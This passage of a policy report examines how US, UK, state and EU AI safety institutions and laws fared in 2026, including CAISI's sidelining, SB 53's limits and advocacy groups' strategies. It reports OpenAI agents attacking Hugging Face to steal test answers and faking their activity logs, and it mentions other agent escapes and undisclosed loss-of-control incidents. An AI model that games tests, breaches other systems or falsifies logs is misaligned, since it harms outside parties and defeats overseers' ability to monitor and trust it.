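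On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them, without explanation. The removal made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had agreed to do, though it didn't itself cancel the agreements.

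### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Their agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

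CAISI already tested models for hacking ability, so the order gave other agencies the lead on some of CAISI's most important work. That same month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

Keeping some results secret can be sensible, because a detailed report on the attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker. The NSA also has far more experience with cyberattacks than a small standards office. But outsiders can't use a classified result to check a company's safety claims or argue for a new law, and an official can ignore it without public embarrassment.

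Publication did not stop all at once. In July, NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. On 13 August, in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan required it to study them. By 8 November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

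### An office without a permanent director

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had already begun. CyberScoop asked about the departure but got no further details. Khanna's letter instead cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall. The public evidence doesn't show which account of Fall's departure is right.

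Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI while still running all of NIST, a job he had formally started only three weeks earlier. He is also an under secretary of commerce, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that CAISI still didn't have one.

Freeman and Jacobs describe long vacancies as one method of hollowing out an office, but a vacancy can also result from ordinary delay. In either case, an acting director with a much larger agency to run has little time to defend a small office.

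ABC News also said that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. This could have increased their influence, because they may reach the president's advisers more easily than they would from deep inside NIST. But it also makes it harder for them to publish findings those advisers dislike, which is a serious loss for advocates who want CAISI to inform Congress and the public.

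### Who made the decisions about new models

While Fall was in charge, the government made several major decisions about frontier models. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which led to both going offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that CAISI had only a small part in these decisions.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision about Anthropic's models. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. He later held technical meetings with the company. But the pressure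 on the department to help restore access came from Bessent and Wiles.

CAISI may have mattered more than this account suggests, because an evaluation can influence a decision without anyone mentioning it to a reporter. Even so, the episode is difficult for advocates of radical optionality. The government had technical experts, access to the model and a legal power strong enough to block it, all of which Winter and Bullock want officials to have when a crisis comes. Yet the experts seem to have had little effect on how officials used that power.

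The White House continued to lead in the autumn through its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. CAISI's staff could help judge the safety auditors that the task force told developers to hire, but no law requires the task force to consult CAISI. In early December, CAISI still had neither a statute nor a full-year budget for 2027.

### What CAISI kept

Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Its staff included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Many people considered its technical team one of the strongest in Washington. The White House was also preparing voluntary standards for AI models, and CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role in them.

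Members of both parties defended CAISI's work. In a June letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, that leading American developers trust CAISI's staff, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work together. Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to explain, by 1 September, the changes in leadership and the missing reports.

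Both men relied heavily on the argument about competition with China, which may be the easiest way to win bipartisan support for CAISI. That argument is less helpful to people worried about American models, because an administration could satisfy much of the concern about China by publishing evaluations of Chinese systems while keeping its findings on Anthropic or OpenAI private.

The letters didn't get publication restored by November, but they make it less likely that anyone would close CAISI without opposition. So far it has lost more of its leadership and public role than of its technical ability. That damage is fairly easy to repair, because a new director could release the unpublished reports within weeks if the staff were still there. But the staff might leave before then, because one reason to accept a lower government salary is the chance to influence decisions.

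Some of CAISI's weakness also predates 2026. Companies never had to cooperate with it and officials never had to follow its advice, so the influence that the administration took away had always depended on goodwill.

### How Britain's institute became more influential

Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so the lack of them can't by itself explain CAISI's position. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later the institute still lacked these powers, according to Transformer.

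The British institute does have much more money and a much larger staff than CAISI. Transformer estimates its funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies a budget of a little under $90 million a year. That estimate includes CAISI's temporary loan. The British budget is nearly nine times CAISI's regular appropriation of $10 million, which helps explain why some comparisons give a much higher ratio.

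The institute's leaders are closer to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to British regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. It therefore has several ways to prompt action on a test result, even though it can't give developers orders.

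Developers' own documents suggest that UK AISI's tests are useful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models and their safety testing, both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Strikingly, neither lists any from CAISI, even though both companies are American and CAISI is the US government's testing office. This is a rough measure, because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. UK AISI also has several times CAISI's staff, so it should find more.

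Part of the difference comes from the two political systems. A British prime minister usually controls a majority in Parliament and has fewer rivals for control of policy, so one adviser's support can matter a great deal. That support can also disappear when the prime minister changes. A Conservative government founded UK AISI in 2023, but Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election.

### What protects an office

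A statute is the clearest protection against abolition. The version of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would order the commerce secretary to establish the centre within 60 days. But no statute can make a president choose a capable director or listen to one. The centre might have more influence if the law required it to send every evaluation to Congress by a fixed date, because lawmakers would at least notice when a report was missing. Sensitive details could go in a classified annex.

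Secure funding also matters. Lewis found that agencies outside the White House's normal budget review lasted about four times as long as otherwise similar ones. Few new offices could copy them, since they are mostly government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts. Money that CAISI can spend over several years would be a more realistic protection. Fees from developers would provide a steadier income, but they might make the office dependent on the companies it tests.

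An office needs somebody powerful who wants it to succeed. UK AISI has supporters close to the prime minister, while CAISI belongs to a department whose main purpose is economic growth. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, and H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a new department would bring its own priorities, and one that works mainly on defence might publish even less.

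People outside the office can also protect it if they rely on its work. Developers use test results to fix their models, businesses use them to choose products, and members of Congress use them as evidence. Joint testing with another country gives the office a partner that may still publish when the office's own government won't. The halt to publication therefore did more damage than it might seem, because it cut CAISI off from many of the people who had a reason to defend it.

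The earlier worked example shows why influence deserves as much attention as survival. A small, voluntary office was better than an early rule if *s* × *a* was above 0.31, where *s* is the chance that the office survives and *a* is the chance that lawmakers act in time. With Lewis's 68 percent for *s* and 70 percent for *a*, the product is 0.48, so the office is better. But if an office that survives has only an even chance of keeping its influence, the product falls to 0.24 and the early rule is better. A statute that raised the chance of survival to 79 percent would increase the product only to 0.28. Raising the chance of keeping influence to 75 percent would increase it to 0.36, even without a statute. The figures for influence are invented, but they suggest that a law guaranteeing CAISI's existence could still give advocates too little in return for their political capital.

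## Do binding rules work and last without a strong office behind them?

A binding rule can also survive on paper and do very little. It needs no director and no annual appropriation, so a president can't weaken it in quite the way the Trump administration weakened CAISI. But lawmakers, officials and courts can empty a rule without repealing it, by several routes:

- *Non-enforcement*: nobody checks whether companies comply, or the enforcer learns of a breach and does nothing.
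- *Delay*: lawmakers or officials postpone the duties, or the penalties for breaking them.
- *Preemption*: federal law displaces a state's rule.
- *Narrow reading*: an agency or court interprets the rule so that it covers very few cases.
- *Obsolescence*: the technology changes until the rule's definitions no longer fit it.

A strong office is the main protection against non-enforcement, and it can warn lawmakers when a definition is going out of date. It can do little about preemption. So how much a rule loses without an office depends on which of these problems occurs, and the first frontier AI laws provide some evidence.

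### California's SB 53 and the agencies behind it

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide when to use their own models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish a report with each new model.

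The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for dealing with such risks. A company has to explain whether and how it manages them, so a weak framework can be legal.

The Legislature gave the work to two existing bodies. Developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which prepares for and responds to disasters. Developers have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

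Cal OES is a sizeable agency, with 1,914 positions and $3 billion for 2026–27, most of it federal money, according to a California Senate budget paper. Its nine divisions include one for public safety communications and a Seismic Safety Commission, but none for AI. Its cybersecurity centre runs the reporting portal, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

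Outsiders can't check these reports because the statute exempts them from California's public records law (text published by Counsel Stack), although the state may pass them to the Legislature, the federal government or other agencies. From 2027 Cal OES will publish an annual summary, but Johnson (2025) of the news site CalMatters points out that it will not name the models involved. If Cal OES misreads a report, hardly anyone else could notice.

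*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the idea behind the law. Frontier companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the evidence to write better rules later.

California has made more progress on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues think it still has to work out which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort through incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

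All of this takes specialists, and the later careers of the report's contributors suggest that hiring them will be hard. Of its 13 writers, one has joined Cal OES, another has gone to Anthropic, and two have gone to Coefficient Giving. Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI.

### The first alleged breach

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without extra safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

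Part of the disagreement was over whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model fell short of that threshold, because an earlier and less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little.

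Even under such a modest rule, someone has to decide whether a company followed its own plan. Here, that meant measuring how well a model could work without supervision. CAISI and UK AISI employ people who can do this, but California has no comparable office. The state could hire outside experts for a lawsuit, but it would first have to decide that the allegation was worth pursuing.

A representative of the attorney general told Fortune that the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Six months later, at a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

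### A cyberattack that no one had to report

That hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company had set them. Under SB 53, the state was supposed to learn of dangerous failures at AI companies, yet OpenAI had no duty to report this one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

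The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) sets out. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems close to this kind of deception. But the law excludes behaviour during an evaluation, and OpenAI was running a test.

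Late amendments narrowed the definition by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' assessments of risk from internal use out of public view.

The rule failed because of how it was drafted. More staff at Cal OES would not have helped, because officials can't demand reports that the law doesn't require. But an office with the power to add new kinds of reportable incident could have closed the gap within months. California has a weaker arrangement. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year (Davis Polk, 2025), but only the Legislature can change them. If legislators act on these reviews,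 the law should go out of date more slowly.

The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it invited. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, published a report in late August. OpenAI had limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the researchers did a good job but barely discussed OpenAI's organizational failures.

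### Suing under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually sued OpenAI, filing the lawsuit on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its experiments endangered anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

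These older laws are broader than SB 53 in some ways. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations. But the fines are smaller. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

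The investigation had already produced information that the reporting law did not. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta had served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

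OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. A spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit is fairly good evidence that a state can act against a frontier developer without a special AI agency. California had a large law office with general powers and a political reason to use them. But the attack was already famous, so nobody had to discover it, and a quiet breach of a safety framework would be much harder to pursue. Legislative analysts had expected the state to enforce SB 53 with eight staff and some consultants, while this one complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta.

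### New York's law comes with an office

New York took a different approach in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025. Frazier (2025) argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, published in Lawfare, that weak state enforcement of that version's vague terms could backfire. A short-staffed attorney general might pursue small developers with weak legal teams and leave the largest ones alone. Judges with little technical training would then decide what counted as a "reasonable" precaution, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes.

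The final law addresses some of this. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and report on them each year. Developers must keep current information about their ownership and business on file with the state, and the law provides for rulemaking, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Officials can therefore clarify a duty before anyone sues over it. The law also drops the vaguest part of the earlier version, a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of disaster.

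The department is a promising home for the office. It supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so it already knows how to inspect powerful companies that are reluctant to share information. It pays for most of its work by charging the firms it supervises. Charging AI developers too would spare the office a yearly budget fight like CAISI's, though it could make the office dependent on the companies it oversees. Bank examiners can't test a frontier model, so the office will also need its own technical staff.

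A dedicated office doesn't guarantee enforcement, either. Frazier recalls that California set up an agency for its privacy law, but the agency missed important deadlines for writing rules and delayed enforcing some provisions. The prediction that officials would avoid the largest developers looks weaker now that California has sued OpenAI, though one lawsuit after a notorious attack is weak evidence about routine enforcement.

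### Illinois relies on auditors

An audit requirement moves much of the checking out of government. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. New York considered a similar requirement, which CSIS found met fierce opposition, and dropped it. California legislators added one to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

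Mandatory audits could fix one weakness of the OpenAI investigation, in which the company chose the investigators and ruled out some of their questions. They would also reduce the number of models the state has to examine itself. But someone has to make sure the auditors are competent and honest. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois has no system for licensing or supervising them, while the Great American AI Act includes one.

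Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent. American accountants largely supervised themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress created a public board to oversee auditors the following year. Frazier raises the more immediate problem that there may not be enough qualified people to audit frontier developers. If several states require audits and their courts interpret the duties differently, each law may need its own specialists. The 2028 start date gives the profession time to grow, but it also allows more than a year of rapid AI progress before the first audit.

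### Europe wrote the rules first

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The European Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026, so for a year the EU AI Office could issue guidance and work with companies but had no penalties to impose. The Commission now has far stronger powers than any American state has given its regulators. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

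The first large test may be close. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' escapes, possibly within the month. The companies may have a defense, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an attack on another company's servers falls into that category. As in California, the drafters thought mainly about released models, while the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before release.

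In May 2024, the Commission announced plans for an AI Office with more than 140 staff, about four times as many as CAISI's 2026 budget would support by the earlier estimate. But only one of the office's five units specialized in AI safety. The others dealt with matters such as robotics, innovation and legal compliance.

Much of the rest of the Act depends on national governments, which supervise AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Frazier reports that Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries in budget crises would spend money on AI regulation instead of public services. In November 2025, nine months before most of the rules for these "high-risk" uses were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. Its reasons included late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. This is a clear case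 of weak capacity leading the Commission to seek a delay, because governments could hardly enforce rules that no one had yet translated into standards.

### How large fines can replace some of the staff

An enforcer deters a company only if the likely penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could save $5 million by skipping a safety test that its framework promises. If *p* is the chance that the state catches and fines the company, and *F* is the fine, then skipping the test costs more than it saves only when

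*p* × *F* > $5 million

The revenue and the saving are invented. The table uses the maximum fine for one violation of each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, first violation | $10 million | Above 50% |
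| EU AI Act | $300 million | Above about 2% |

On these numbers, SB 53's fines couldn't deter the company however well staffed the enforcement office was, while Europe's could deter it with quite a small office. Frazier had already worried that a large developer would treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, and New York then cut the maximum for a first violation to $1 million.

The real incentives are stronger than the table shows. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly cap the penalties for one day, so a state might count several violations at once. A company caught lying about safety could also lose customers and employees, or face a lawsuit like California's. But a regulator would rarely impose the maximum for one missed test, so the European figure is too high. Still, an advocate with little influence left might do better to push for a higher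 fine than for ten more inspectors.

### State laws and Washington

The federal government may try to remove a state's AI law however well the state enforces it. Several bills in Congress would displace such laws. CSIS reports that an executive order of December 2025 has already created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A state agency can help defend its law by showing that the law works, but it can't stop Congress from overriding it. A lawsuit can also make companies and officials hesitate, even if the state eventually wins.

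Federal rules don't face this threat, but they face a different one in court.

### Vague laws after *Loper Bright*

Suppose Congress orders developers to take "appropriate" precautions and leaves the details to an expert agency. The agency decides this means outside testing before every release, and a developer sues. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 Supreme Court case.

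The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they don't have to accept its reading just because it is reasonable. In the AI example, the agency would have to convince the court that the law, correctly read, lets it require outside testing.

This strengthens the case for writing duties into the law. If the statute is vague, even a capable office could spend years developing a requirement that a court then strikes down. If the statute plainly requires outside testing before release, a developer has much less room to challenge that requirement.

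But detailed statutes go out of date, as the Audio Home Recording Act did. Congress can reduce that danger by stating explicitly which decisions it leaves to the agency. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that a statute may authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details within limits. Judges then check that the agency stayed within those limits and reasoned properly. The Great American AI Act takes this approach in part. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would let the commerce secretary write rules to implement its frontier provisions, including criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial".

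Advocates drafting a federal bill could therefore put the main duty in the statute and expressly leave the thresholds and test methods to the agency. The agency would still need staff who can write them. *Loper Bright* doesn't govern how state courts treat state agencies, so it has little direct effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Whether companies come to defend a rule

Some laws last because repealing them would cost the people they affect money. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik traced what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but it left Congress free to create new ones, and lobbyists soon persuaded it to do so. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted much better. Congress abolished the board that had controlled routes and fares, and airlines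 reorganized their networks around competition, so going back would have been very expensive for them.

Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to invest in ways that depend on the new one. A safety law might do this if developers hired compliance teams, built testing systems and then wanted their competitors to bear the same costs.

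OpenAI's behaviour seems at first to fit. The company did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It then backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information.

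But one company's request is weak evidence for Patashnik's mechanism, and the timing suggests another cause. OpenAI made the request weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it badly needed to show that it took the problem seriously. SB 53 had also required little new investment from the leading developers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

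Illinois may provide better evidence after 2028. If audit firms hire specialists and earn a steady income from SB 315, they will have a reason to oppose repeal. Developers that have paid for several audits may not want new competitors to avoid them, though these developers might also lobby for easier audits.

A company may defend its safety duties but not the state law that created them. OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. It could support a federal law that copied SB 53's requirements and overrode the state law.

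Airline deregulation also had an advantage that safety rules lack, because nobody had to inspect airlines to make sure they were competing. A developer can support a safety law in public, pay for a compliance team and still skip an inconvenient test. Companies' support may keep the law in force, but someone independent still has to check whether they obey it.

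## How have advocacy groups chosen since 2023?

Most AI safety groups have asked for both institutional capacity and binding rules, sometimes in the same month, rather than choosing between them. Which one they emphasized has depended heavily on what lawmakers were already considering. Their requests are fairly easy to trace because their letters, model bills and endorsements are public.

It is much harder to find out where their effort went. Signing a letter takes a group far less work than campaigning for a bill, which may occupy its staff for a year. American lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the bills they worked on and their total spending, but they don't have to divide that total between bills. A group that lobbied for CAISI's budget and for a licensing law would report one figure for both. Better evidence comes from the few occasions when a group gave something up for a position,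 such as by paying for advertising or opposing a bill that offered money it had asked for.

### The first requests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology, became one of the best-known advocates of strict limits in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The following month it published broader recommendations for governments, which included compulsory audits, controls on access to large amounts of computing power and legal liability for harm, as well as national AI agencies and more public money for safety research. No legislature was about to vote on these proposals, so the institute did not have to say which it would give up.

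The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's lobbying group, turned a similar list into a bill. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have introduced permits for advanced AI and created a federal regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The regulator could have used emergency powers against an imminent threat, and violators could have faced criminal as well as civil liability. A revised version, the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025), kept the regulator and its emergency powers but based permits on audits by independent private firms.

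Green-Lowe was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass such a bill soon, and mainly wanted to have one ready for a crisis. In the meantime, the group published smaller requests each year. For 2025 it chose whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an account by a former staff member, counts 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years. The group also held eight briefings for aides, on subjects including cybersecurity, education and the workforce.

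Some of the group's clearest results were in building government capacity. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. The former employee's examples of these edits are wider powers for a safety office, financial independence for safety officials, and new authority for agencies that could use it well. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the group's last newsletter, Kraus listed eight bills that the group had endorsed but Congress had not passed. About half would mainly have helped the government understand AI risks or prepare for them, for example by improving its monitoring of security incidents. The group's best-known proposal was a licensing law, but much of its everyday work was closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

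### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The group ran out of money in 2025. Green-Lowe wrote that traditional donors had declined to pay for its work and that it would close within 30 days unless others stepped in. No one did so in time. The former employee accepts that some of the fault lay with the group, which had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction. Two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with the donors' thinking said these problems mattered more than any general objection to advocacy.

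The closure is therefore weak evidence that asking for a licensing law was a mistake, but it does show how much the groups' choices depend on donors. By the former employee's estimate, less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and the field had three to five governance researchers for every advocate. Donors had reason to be cautious, because a clumsy campaign can make one political party hostile to the whole subject, while a failed research project usually wastes only its own funding. But as a result, the group with a finished licensing bill closed a little over a year before the Hugging Face attack, the sort of crisis it had been preparing for.

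### The same groups in Sacramento and Washington

In 2024 many safety groups supported both California's SB 1047 and the US AI Safety Institute. The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode, and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. At the end of July, while the bill was still before the state Legislature, the first two also joined a coalition that asked Congress to write the institute into law. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy also joined, as did Meta and OpenAI, which both opposed SB 1047 that summer.

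Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did the most to organize these coalitions. In April 2024 it joined the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and three other organizations in leading a request for full funding of NIST's AI work, and more than 80 organizations, companies and universities signed the request. In October it led another appeal for codification with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. In ARI's announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, its president, Brad Carson, called codification the "single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass before the end of the year. He also called it an easy, bipartisan step, but Congress didn't take it.

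Advocates had therefore already done some of the institution-building that Leicht recommended two months later. His criticism of the early campaigns is still partly fair, because SB 1047 drew far more public debate than the institute did. But the institute's supporters had the backing of more than 60 organizations, including some of the largest companies in the industry, and still failed. A quieter campaign in California seems unlikely to have won them floor time in Congress.

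### 2025: keeping state law alive

The groups' main federal success in 2025 was helping to stop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode helped organize a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Its lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Another letter against federal preemption, which ARI publicized that year, had 280 signatories from 43 states, including 103 Republicans.

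This campaign preserved the states' power to impose duties on developers, but it created no office or new duty. The groups soon relied on that power. Encode and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action had failed the year before with a bill that would have imposed a standard of care. They returned to sponsor SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, another safety group, and settled for a law that mostly requires disclosure.

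Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025 that the administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute during the fight over the freeze. If the previous year's campaign to write the institute into law had succeeded, officials might have needed Congress's help to change its name or mission. The public record doesn't show how much effort any group put into objecting. A small policy staff trying to save every state AI law at once probably had little time to contest the new name.

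### ARI's letter of April 2026

On 21 April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the House appropriators to request more money for NIST and CAISI. The letter used arguments that a Republican committee would find comfortable, such as American competitiveness and the administration's own AI Action Plan, and did not mention catastrophic risk. But the signatories did connect capacity with later rules. They described technical standards and objective tests as "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework", which is close to the case for building capacity first.

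ARI was promoting compulsory testing only three weeks later. It commissioned a poll of 750 Republican voters, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71 percent preferred mandatory independent testing of AI models, while 17 percent preferred to leave testing to the companies. The full results, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), also show that 77 percent supported a plan the White House was considering, under which the government would test advanced systems before release. Advocacy groups choose their own poll questions, so the percentages deserve some caution. The timing is more useful, because it shows that ARI was making a public case for binding requirements in mid-May, two months before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

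In June ARI had to choose between two of its goals, because the Great American AI Act combined $100 million for CAISI with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the week the draft appeared, ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

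The $100 million was only an authorization, so ARI wasn't turning down money that CAISI was sure to receive. ARI may also have expected Congress to authorize the same sum later without the preemption. Even so, the advertisements are better evidence of ARI's priorities than the April letter, because they cost money and risked annoying a sympathetic Democrat. Other groups made the same judgement in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which welcomed the draft's support for federal standards-setting but replied that Congress could pass that separately at any time.

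### The Hugging Face attack in Washington

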